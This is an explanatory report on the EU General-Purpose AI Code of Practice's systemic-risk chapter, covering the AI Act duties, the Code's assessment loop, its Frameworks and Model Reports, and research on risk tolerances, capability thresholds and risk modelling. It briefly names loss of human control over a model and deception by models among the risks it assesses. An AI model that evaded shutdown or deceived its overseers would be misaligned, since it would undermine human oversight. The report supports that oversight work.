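# Systemic risk modelling and acceptance criteria in the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

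## The AI Act's systemic risk duties and the Code that spells them out

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that companies can follow to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025. It covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and has three chapters: transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter (hereafter "the Code") applies only to the most capable models. A company that signs it agrees to describe how such a model could lead to large-scale harm, estimate how likely and severe that harm would be, and go ahead with the model only if the risk meets criteria the company set beforehand.

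The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions apply in stages. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the providers of general-purpose AI models, which are the companies that place these models on the EU market. According to the Commission's published answers on these models, the rules cover providers even if they have no base in the EU.

### Which models carry systemic risk

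The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can form part of many different products. Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers of models "with systemic risk" have further duties.

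Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that other firms build on it. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as the best models improve.

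Capability is hard to measure directly, so the legislators added training compute as a proxy. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or FLOP. A floating-point operation is one step of computer arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with a fractional part. A data centre that performs a billion billion of them per second would need about 116 days to reach 10^25. The AI Office's guide figure for counting as a general-purpose model at all is a hundredth of that, 10^23 FLOP, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*.

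A provider whose model passes the threshold must notify the Commission. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that, under the Act's recitals, providers should know before training ends that their model will pass it, because training on this scale takes considerable planning. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 let a provider challenge the presumption of systemic risk by arguing from the model's actual capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), on Technology's Legal Edge. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, based on factors such as evaluation results, the number of users and the model's access to tools. Article 51 also tasks the Commission with amending the threshold as algorithms and hardware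 become more efficient.

### The four duties in Article 55

*Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, contains the duties that apply only to providers of models with systemic risk. They must:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, which includes adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave);
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including the sources of those risks;
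- keep track of serious incidents, and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

This list does not mention risk scenarios, risk tiers or acceptance criteria. It states the duty to "assess and mitigate" in a single sentence, without specifying a method or an acceptable level of risk. Article 56, on codes of practice, adds that the procedures in a code should be proportionate to the risks and take their severity and probability into account. All more specific detail comes from the Code.

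These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Companies that had a model on the market before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to bring it into line, according to the European Commission's AI Act help pages. On 24 August 2026, the AI Office used its new powers to send providers its first formal requests for information, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026).

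### What following the Code proves

Signing the Code is optional, but Article 55 of the AI Act binds every provider of a model with systemic risk. Commentators often write, incorrectly, that adherence to the Code brings a "presumption of conformity", which would oblige the authorities to treat a signatory as compliant unless they could show otherwise. A copy of Wikipedia's article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* makes a similar claim, that regulators will assume a provider following the Code meets the corresponding legal requirements.

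The wording of the Act does not support that reading. Article 55(2) covers the systemic risk duties, and Article 53(4), which the European Commission's *Article 53* page reproduces, covers the duties of all general-purpose providers. Both provisions separate the same three situations:

- A provider that complies with a European harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, enjoys the presumption of conformity as far as the standard covers the duty.
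- A provider that adheres to a code of practice "may rely on" it to demonstrate compliance, until a harmonised standard is available.
- A provider that does neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

The presumption therefore applies to standards, and Article 56 does not extend it to codes either. The original version let the Commission approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity within the Union", wording still shown in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56*. In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation whose official text is on EUR-Lex, replaced that paragraph and removed the power. Under the new paragraph, the Commission assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, taking "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, which brings together the member states.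 The Commission then publishes the result.

The Code has passed an assessment of this kind. On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission reports that the Commission and the Board have confirmed the Code as an adequate voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance. However, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues state in the opening objectives of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. The AI Office could therefore accept that a signatory had followed the Code and still find a breach of Article 55.

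The Commission does, however, offer signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance by other methods. The Code does not add to the law. The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *EU Commission publishes its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* (2025), quotes the official description of the Code as guidance that helps providers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones".

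### Who wrote it and who has signed

Thirteen independent experts drafted the three chapters, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The cover of the safety and security chapter lists nine of them. Matthias Samwald chaired one working group, with Marta Ziosi and Alexander Zacherl as vice-chairs. The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio chaired another, with Daniel Privitera and Nitarshan Rajkumar, and the former Member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake chaired a third, with Anka Reuel and Markus Anderljung.

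In the summer of 2024, the European Commission invited model providers, other businesses, civil society groups, rightsholders and academics to take part in drafting the Code, which it planned to finish by April 2025. The experts published three drafts, the first in November 2024, and delivered the final version about ten weeks after the legal deadline of 2 May 2025. The provisions on risk changed during drafting, so an article about "the Code" from early 2025 describes a different text from the final version.

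Signing the Code signals a provider's intent to adhere to it, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). About 26 companies had signed by 1 August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). In September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 names. Six were large American developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. The others were France's Mistral AI, Germany's Aleph Alpha, Cohere, ServiceNow, WRITER, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Almawave, Fastweb, Domyn, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

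Meta announced before the first list of signatories came out that it would not sign the Code, and it was still not listed in September 2026. For any model with systemic risk, Meta has to satisfy the Commission through the "alternative adequate means" of Article 55(2). The list may also overstate how many companies have to carry out the risk assessment. The Commission describes the safety and security chapter as relevant only to a small number of providers, and a company with no model in that class can sign without having to do the assessment.

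### The assessment from start to finish

The Code consists of ten Commitments, each divided into numbered Measures. Measure 1.2 sets out the full assessment as a loop. The signatory:

1. identifies the systemic risks that stem from the model (Commitment 2);
2. analyses each of them (Commitment 3);
3. determines whether they are acceptable (Measure 4.1);
4. if they are not, puts safety or security mitigations in place and starts again from the beginning (Measure 4.2 and Commitments 5 and 6).

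Identification combines an open search with a fixed list. For the search, under Measure 2.1, the signatory compiles the risks its model could pose within five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then decides which of these risks are systemic by considering their nature, such as how fast the harm would unfold and whether anyone could reverse it, and their sources, such as the model's abilities, its tendencies and the tools it can use.

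The fixed list is in Appendix 1.4. Its four "specified systemic risks" go into every signatory's assessment, whatever the open search turns up:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN): the model enables attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials, for instance by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors.
- Loss of control: people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
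- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of high-stakes decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

News reports do not always match this list. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) listed the risks that providers must address as cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. It omitted CBRN and included fundamental rights, which are one of the five broad types in the open search, not a specified risk.

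For each risk it identifies, the signatory writes risk scenarios describing how the risk might materialise (Measure 2.2). The analysis under Commitment 3 builds on these scenarios. The signatory gathers model-independent information, for example from past incidents or expert interviews, and evaluates the model itself. It models the risk by working out the pathways from the model to the harm, and estimates the probability and severity of that harm. Monitoring after release adds new evidence to the analysis.

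The signatory then decides whether the risks are acceptable by comparing the results with acceptance criteria it has already written down, allowing a safety margin for error and change. Under Measure 4.2, it may proceed with developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or look likely to become unacceptable soon, the signatory must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. It adds mitigations, such as filters on the model's outputs or tighter protection against theft, and repeats the identification, analysis and acceptance decision.

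A signatory completes the whole process at least once before it places a model on the market. It repeats the process when it has reason to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds, and every six months for its most capable models, with a few exceptions. In between, it runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, which may be based on elapsed time, training compute or stage of development.

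Appendix 2 lets a signatory treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" if the model scores no higher than a "safe reference model" on relevant benchmarks, and the signatory foresees no materially different scenario and knows of no other reason to expect more risk. The signatory can then skip some later duties, including the six-monthly update if the comparison holds for every risk it has identified. A model that was on the market before the Code came out can serve as the reference without having gone through the full process, if the signatory knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

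### The Framework and the Model Report

Signatories report all this to the AI Office in two documents. One is the Safety and Security Framework, each signatory's standing policy for all its models with systemic risk. Under Measure 1.1, it contains the acceptance criteria and the reasons for them, an outline of the mitigations each risk level would require, and estimates of when the company will build a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached. It also lists who in the company is responsible for what.

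The signatory must approve its Framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission of a model and no later than two weeks before placing that model on the market. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. At least every 12 months from the model's release, the signatory reviews whether the Framework is still adequate and whether its staff have followed it.

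The Model Report applies that policy to a particular model. The signatory presents the results of its risk modelling, its risk estimates and all relevant evaluation results. It includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation so that outsiders can judge the scores. Under Measure 7.2, the signatory also explains in detail why the risks are acceptable and describes the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail.

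The signatory must give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may provide the full version up to 15 business days later, but it must provide an interim report, including the justification, without delay. No Measure requires the signatory to wait for the AI Office's approval before releasing the model.

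Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish only summaries of both documents, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summaries leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken the signatories' safeguards.

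## The researchers' proposal: from a risk tolerance to measurable indicators

Under the Code, each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. Researchers were proposing what such criteria should contain before the Code's first draft came out. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that 16 AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to set thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. The pledge let each company choose what to measure, such as the model's capabilities, its safeguards or the risk itself. Companies have mostly chosen capabilities. A typical policy describes a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and commits the company to stronger safeguards once a model has that ability.

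A capability threshold does not show how much risk remains after safeguards are in place, or how much risk is acceptable. Three papers published between June 2024 and early 2025 propose ways to connect what developers can measure to a level of harm that society would accept. The most complete scheme comes from SaferAI, a research organisation that specialises in AI risk management.

### Risk tolerance, risk indicators and control indicators

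Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) adapt methods from aviation and nuclear power in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. Under this framework, a developer first sets a risk tolerance, the level of risk it commits not to exceed. The researchers prefer to express the tolerance as a probability and a severity over a period, such as less than an X% chance of $Y million in economic damage per year. Where severity is hard to quantify, they accept a numerical probability for a described event, such as a limit of 10% per year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

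Nobody can read such a probability directly off a model. The developer therefore translates the tolerance into two kinds of measurement:

- A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable sign that stands in for the level of risk. The most important KRI is the model's capability, for instance its score on a set of tasks. Others track the outside world, such as criminals' growing use of language models.
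- A key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable sign of how well the safeguards work. It might be a security rating that reflects how hard the model is to steal, or the number of times per month that users get around its restrictions.

Campos and colleagues also want KCIs for what they call assurance processes. Once a model can cause serious harm, capability tests cannot show that it is safe, so the developer needs positive evidence that it will not cause that harm. One possible indicator is the share of the model's internal components that researchers can reverse-engineer accurately. In early 2025, no such process offered strong guarantees for large language models.

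Each KRI threshold is paired with a KCI threshold. If a model reaches the KRI threshold, its safeguards must reach the matching KCI threshold. If the developer cannot achieve that, it must pause development until it can.

The pairs follow from a relationship between three quantities. Risk rises with capability and falls with better controls. If R(k, c) is the estimated risk from a model with capability k under controls of strength c, and T is the risk tolerance, the developer must keep R(k, c) ≤ T. Fixing any two of the tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold determines the third:

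- With a given tolerance and capability, the developer can work out the weakest controls that would be enough.
- With a given tolerance and set of controls, it can work out the highest capability it may allow.
- With a given capability and set of controls, it can work out the lowest tolerance it could claim to meet.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model without safeguards would have a 4% chance per year of causing a particular disaster, and that the tolerance is 1%. The controls then have to remove three quarters of the risk. If the best available controls remove only half, the developer must stop at a less capable model, one with a 2% chance without safeguards. A developer that released the stronger model anyway would be accepting a 2% risk, even if its policy set the tolerance at 1%.

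Campos and colleagues expect capability to be the main thing developers can adjust, because few mitigations exist for the gravest risks. They also argue that companies already accept some level of risk through their choice of safeguards. Since the companies do not state that level, outsiders generally cannot tell what it is.

To calculate R, the developer needs a risk model, which breaks the path from the AI model to the harm into steps, with an estimate for each. Campos and colleagues suggest a Delphi survey, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and can revise them after seeing the group's answers. For example, the experts might decide which hacking tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of deploying malware in a large American company by 10 percentage points. Those tasks would then form a benchmark that, unlike most, has a known real-world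 meaning, because the experts chose them for their effect on the risk.

A numerical tolerance also works as a budget. A developer that wants to build a particularly strong coding model could allot more of its permitted risk to cyber misuse, which would leave less for other dangers. Campos and colleagues want developers to do most of this work before the final training run, because safeguards can take a long time to build and a release deadline creates commercial pressure to compromise on them. During training, the developer would measure the KRIs repeatedly, aiming for upper-bound estimates of capability so that the model could not cross a threshold unnoticed.

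### A worked example, and the missing link in it

To illustrate a pair of thresholds, Campos and colleagues use Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking exercises in areas such as cryptography and web security. The exercises are of the "capture the flag" type, in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Their rule, which they label as fictional, has three parts:

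- KRI threshold: the model scores 60% on Cybench.
- KCI threshold: the developer maintains security level 3, from a scale by researchers at the policy institute RAND that ranks how well a company protects its models from theft.
- Risk tolerance: the chance of causing $500 million in economic damage stays below 1% per year.

The original sentence refers to damages "below $500M below 1% per year", which is garbled and only makes sense as a limit on the chance of damage of at least $500 million. The example is also incomplete as a safety rule, because protecting the model against theft doesn't stop a paying customer from using it for hacking. A real policy would need a deployment KCI as well.

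The link between the three figures is difficult to justify, including the choice of 60% rather than 40%. In a footnote to the example, Campos and colleagues concede that establishing such links "remains challenging" with current practices. They add in their conclusion that existing methods cannot rigorously demonstrate that a given KCI threshold keeps the risk below the tolerance.

SaferAI has since tried to establish some of these links. In a 2025 pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, experts estimated the probability that one step of an attack on a large company would succeed. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) then built nine complete models of cyber-attacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, using Cybench and a second benchmark, BountyBench, as the KRIs. They advise against using their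 exact numbers for decisions yet.

The example also shows how quickly an indicator can stop being useful. Murray and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, scored about 20% on Cybench, and that Claude 4.5 scored about 60% later that year. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview then solved every exercise in the 35-task subset that Anthropic runs. The results in RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggest that capture-the-flag tests in general may be approaching saturation. Once every new model scores 100%, the benchmark can no longer show which is more dangerous. The developer then needs a harder one, and experts have to work out again what each score implies for the risk.

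### The case for and against risk thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a less binding role for such numbers eight months before Campos and colleagues made their proposal. They use "risk threshold" for what the SaferAI researchers call a risk tolerance. An example is a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points.

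Koessler and colleagues compare risk thresholds with thresholds for training compute and for capabilities. Training compute is easy to measure, even in advance, but it is a poor measure of danger, so they would use it only as a first filter, much as the AI Act does. Capabilities are a better proxy for risk, and developers can test for them. Risk matters most, but estimates of it are still highly unreliable. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

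A company following this advice would first choose an acceptable level of risk. It would then model a few of the most important routes to harm and look for the capability level at which the estimated risk becomes unacceptable. That level becomes the capability threshold, and reaching it triggers safeguards that should bring the risk back down. Koessler and colleagues observed that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was. This can make a threshold too strict, since other obstacles may stop attackers even if the model helps them.

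They give five arguments for risk thresholds:

- The limit applies to harm itself. A limit on compute or capability can catch a harmless model.
- Different dangers can share a unit, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage, which helps a company divide its safety spending consistently. Capability thresholds set separately for cyber-attacks and biological weapons may allow much more risk in one area than in the other.
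- A threshold ties the risk estimate to a decision, so the company cannot simply file the estimate away.
- A company that has fixed its limit in advance cannot look at the results and then argue that the risk is acceptable.
- Regulators can set the permitted risk without prescribing particular safeguards, which may soon be out of date. Companies then have a reason to look for cheaper and more effective ones.

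Koessler and colleagues concede that the benefit of consistent spending could come from risk estimates alone, without a threshold. They also acknowledge a weakness in the argument for fixing the limit in advance. If the limit cannot move, a company has more reason to produce a low estimate, and the uncertainty in the calculations makes this easy. They suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors. A company could also divide the estimate among several assessors. For a biological attack, one might estimate how much the model helps with acquiring the material, and another how much it helps with releasing it.

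Another objection is that AI, like electricity, has so many uses that developers cannot foresee all the consequences and should not have to answer for them. Koessler and colleagues accept the concern but note that the law often has to decide which consequences a person is responsible for. Regulators could limit the thresholds to single events that cause large-scale harm, particularly where no company further down the supply chain could be held accountable.

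Choosing a number is also morally difficult, because it involves putting a value on human life and deciding how cautious to be under uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues answer that companies already make this choice implicitly whenever they release a model.

Koessler and colleagues consider the most serious objection to be that the risk is extremely hard to estimate. There have been few incidents to learn from, and researchers do not understand well why AI systems fail. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. Koessler and colleagues therefore say that risk thresholds should "inform" decisions, not "determine" them, until the estimates improve.

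Crossing a risk threshold might oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests, but it would not automatically stop a release. A company could also keep a capability threshold that seemed too lax given its own risk estimates, if the capability had substantial benefits or there were good reasons to distrust the estimates. Companies could often use this second exception, because at present there is nearly always a reason to distrust an estimate of AI risk.

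### What aviation and nuclear power do

Both papers look to industries where regulators have set numerical limits for decades. Koessler and colleagues collected examples, including these:

| Industry | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion per flight hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year; broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000 per year |
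| Dutch nuclear power | An accident that kills 10, 100 or 1,000 people | 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10 million or 1 in 1 billion per year, respectively |

The aviation limit is equivalent to one catastrophic failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. The two British nuclear limits are far apart, and between them the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means adding safety measures until the cost of another one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Under the Dutch rule, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely, which reflects a special aversion to large disasters.

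Some regulators arrived at such figures by looking at the risks people accept in everyday activities such as driving, and a few by systematically weighing costs against benefits. Most appear to have copied other industries or countries, which may explain why a limit of one in a million per year for an individual's risk of death is so common. Regulators agree much less on large accidents. British rules for transporting dangerous substances treat a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident with 1,000 deaths as acceptable. Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels accept only one in 100 billion, which is 100,000 times stricter.

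A numerical risk limit also means little unless its scope is clear. The American space industry used to have a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards during a rocket launch: debris, toxic release and blast. It later replaced them with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined, which sounds more lenient but allows about the same total risk. An AI developer would face similar choices. A limit on the risk over 12 months would fit the business calendar, but it could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

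Where AI adds to an existing danger, such as cybercrime, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the increase in risk rather than the total. They want developers to state this increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The baseline for measuring the increase is less clear. If each company assumed that its competitors would release dangerous models anyway, every company could claim that its own model added little risk.

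*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compared five industries, including aviation and nuclear power, and found that all of them combine probabilistic estimates with fixed requirements. A nuclear plant, for example, must withstand certain severe accidents, such as a major break in a coolant pipe, under pessimistic assumptions. This requirement is pass-or-fail and applies however unlikely the accident is.

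AI developers struggle to offer an equivalent guarantee. Engineers design a reactor from known components, but a model's internal workings emerge from training, and its developers have no complete description of them. If AI regulators borrowed only the numerical limits, they would leave out the part of the system that makes those limits credible. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into models that developers can prove are safe.

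### Conservative thresholds for "intolerable" risks

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, want "good, not perfect" thresholds that developers can adopt now, before anyone knows how to estimate the risks reliably. Besides weapons, cyber-attacks, manipulation and loss of human oversight, the eight kinds of risk they cover include deception by models, toxic content, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption.

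Most of their thresholds are descriptions. In cyber security, for example, one threshold is a model with enough expertise to help create new or highly sophisticated attacks. They give more precise figures for CBRN weapons. A model would pose an intolerable risk if, at any relevant stage of an attack, it did one of the following:

- raised the attacker's probability of success by at least 25 percentage points;
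- raised the accuracy, completeness or another key quality of the attack plan by at least 25 points on a 100-point scale;
- took a non-expert at least halfway to the level of a human expert, provided that this was an improvement of at least 10 points.

Developers could measure this with a human uplift study. One group of participants uses the internet to plan a fictitious attack, and another uses both the internet and the model. Experts then rate the plans. If the first group averages 30 out of 100 for accuracy and the second averages 55, the model has reached the threshold.

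These figures include a safety margin. Raman and colleagues set the threshold at a "substantial" increase in danger so that developers react before it becomes "severe". Statistical uncertainty also counts against the model. If the study finds an increase of 20 points with a plausible range of 10 to 30, that range includes the threshold, so the developer should repeat the study with more participants.

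Raman and colleagues also argue that some thresholds should ignore the model's safeguards, because users can easily bypass nearly all of them or remove them with further training. This conflicts with the SaferAI scheme, in which stronger safeguards allow a more capable model. If safeguards are that unreliable, a developer has little basis for claiming a high KCI for them and has to limit the model's capability instead. Campos and colleagues come close to the same conclusion when they describe capability as the main variable that developers can control.

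Raman and colleagues accept internet searches and textbooks as baselines, but they warn against comparing a new model only with existing ones, because each release could then be slightly more dangerous than the last and still pass. The problem is worst for models with openly published weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned), because a developer cannot withdraw the weights after release.

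The 25-point line is much easier to test than a yearly probability of disaster, but in Campos and colleagues' terms it is a KRI threshold rather than a risk tolerance, because it measures how much help an attacker would get and not how many people would try. An increase of 25 points would lead to one extra successful attack every 400 years if there were one attempt per century, and one every year if there were four attempts per year. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds should ideally come with an explicit risk tolerance and estimates of likelihood.

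### How binding the number should be, and who should set it

All three papers call for setting limits before the test results come in. They use scenarios to connect a model's capabilities to harm, and under all three, developers would rely on capability tests in their daily work. The papers differ most on how much authority a numerical risk tolerance should have while the estimates behind it are weak.

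Suppose a company has a risk tolerance of 1% per year for some disaster, and a new analysis suggests that its capability threshold allows a 3% risk. Under the SaferAI scheme, the company must strengthen its controls or stop development. Koessler and colleagues say it should take the estimate seriously but may keep the threshold if it has good reasons. Raman and colleagues would try to avoid the situation by setting a cautious capability threshold from the start, but without a stated tolerance, nobody could tell whether that threshold was cautious enough.

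A binding limit lets outsiders hold a company to a definite number, but it also creates the most pressure to skew the risk estimate. As long as experts can defend figures of both 0.5% and 3% for the same model, a company under a strict 1% limit has a strong incentive to prefer the lower one. An advisory limit reduces that incentive, but the company can overrule the limit. How strict the rule should be therefore depends largely on how good risk estimates can become and whether someone other than the developer checks them.

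Raman and colleagues are stricter than the others in holding that no benefit could justify an intolerable risk. Koessler and colleagues, by contrast, say that regulators should always consider the benefits when they choose the level of risk to tolerate. But Raman and colleagues do not demand a halt every time a model crosses one of their thresholds, and for some risks they would accept closer risk management or restrictions on particular uses.

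On who should set the level, the papers largely agree:

- Campos and colleagues assign the task to regulators acting through democratically legitimate processes, as in aviation. Until that happens, they want developers to set and document their own tolerance, consult the public, and justify any significant departure from the norms of other industries.
- Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice because the public would suffer much of the harm. They encourage companies to start experimenting with risk thresholds in the meantime.
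- Raman and colleagues say that industry cannot do this alone, partly because tolerance for risk varies between countries. Damage to infrastructure that a rich country could afford might be catastrophic for a poorer one. They cite a survey in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds.

In a later version of the SaferAI proposal, Touzet and colleagues divide the work further. Developers would model the risk, independent experts would audit the results, and regulators would compare them with a preset risk tolerance before allowing the AI model's release.

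Industry practice has not caught up with any of these schemes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 assessment, gave one company 24% for turning its risk tolerance into measurable criteria. The company had named the biology benchmarks it would run, but not the scores that would cause concern. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., April 2026) found that developers still mostly used capability thresholds as a substitute for risk. Ziosi, who had helped to draft the Code, and her co-authors listed how to tie acceptance criteria to actual harm among the field's unsolved problems.

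## Risk scenarios and risk modelling

A model's score on a hacking benchmark becomes evidence about harm only once someone has worked out how an attacker would use the skill it tests and what else the attack would need. The Code requires this work in Measures 2.2 (scenarios) and 3.3 (modelling), but neither Measure prescribes a method.

### A category, a scenario, a risk model and an evaluation

Discussions of AI risk often blur four things that the Code keeps apart:

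| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk category | A broad kind of harm | Cyber offence |
| Risk scenario | A course of events by which the AI model could lead to that harm | Criminals use the model to take over a hospital's network and encrypt its files |
| Risk model | An analysis of the steps between the AI model and the harm | Break-in, takeover and encryption, and how each depends on the one before |
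| Model evaluation | A test of the AI model itself | How often the model can take over a practice network |

Samwald and colleagues define risk modelling in the glossary as "a structured process aimed at specifying pathways" by which a systemic risk could arise. They avoided the more common term "threat modelling" because it has a narrower meaning in cybersecurity. Under their definition, a risk model must specify pathways but does not have to include numbers, although numbers make mistakes easier to find.

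Suppose, as an invented example, that criminals make 200 attempts a year to disable hospitals with ransomware. In each attempt they must break into the network, take control of it, and encrypt the files before the staff can react. They break in half of the time. After a break-in they have a 20% chance of taking control, and after a takeover they have a 30% chance of encrypting the files. The expected number of successful attacks per year is:

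200 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 6

A company now plans to release an AI model that is good at taking control of networks. If all the criminals use it, and it raises the probability of a takeover from 0.2 to 0.3, the result is:

200 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 9

The AI model would therefore add three successful attacks a year.

### What the Measures require and what they leave open

Signatories compile their list of risks under Measure 2.1. For the open search, a signatory draws on outside information, what it knows about its own model and similar ones, and anything relevant that the AI Office or its scientific panel has published or passed on. It must consider examples ranging from major accidents to the concentration of power and the welfare of animals and other non-humans. Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of risk: 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies and 13 features of the model's design or surroundings,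 such as the number and motivation of people who might misuse it. The four specified systemic risks are always on the list, so every signatory has at least four risks to write scenarios for.

Measure 2.2, which is one sentence long, requires risk scenarios to be "appropriate", including in their number and level of detail. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. The measure sets no minimum number of scenarios and provides no template, so one signatory might write two paragraphs about cyber-attacks and another 50 pages.

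The right number of scenarios to model is hard to determine because the possibilities multiply quickly. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes a scenario by its attacker, target and type of attack. Using existing lists of each, the SaferAI researchers found 560 combinations for cyber offence alone and modelled nine of them. They chose mainly attacks that were common in the past, were realistic for the type of attacker, and would probably benefit from AI.

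Experts find a narrow step in a risk scenario easier to estimate than a broad one, and developers can match it to a particular benchmark. But a more detailed scenario leaves out more of the ways an attacker might succeed. If each expert imagines a different mechanism for a step, their combined estimates may not describe any real attack.

Measure 3.3 sets a stricter standard for risk modelling than Measure 2.2 sets for risk scenarios. The signatory must use "at least state-of-the-art" methods, build on its scenarios, and take account of the information gathered in identifying and analysing the risk. The glossary defines "best practice" as what providers of these models accept as best, and "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". A signatory therefore cannot defend its method just by showing that its competitors use the same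 one. The recitals allow a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the systemic risk.

The glossary does not name any method that meets the standard. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that there is no consensus on what the state of the art is. They held a workshop with 22 experts and identified unresolved questions about almost every part of the process, from the structure of risk models to who should maintain them. Several of the co-authors work at SaferAI, which developed one of the most advanced methods, and even they do not treat the matter as settled. Methods at the forefront of research can still be unreliable, so a signatory could meet the standard with a method whose inventors advise against relying on its results.

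The signatory first chooses its own assumptions and methods. In its Model Report, it must explain its assumptions about how people will use the model. Under Measure 10.1, it must also keep track of its reasons for relying on a particular state-of-the-art method and give them to the AI Office on request. The AI Office can then dispute the choice, but no Measure requires it to approve a method beforehand.

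### How outside information and evaluations feed the model

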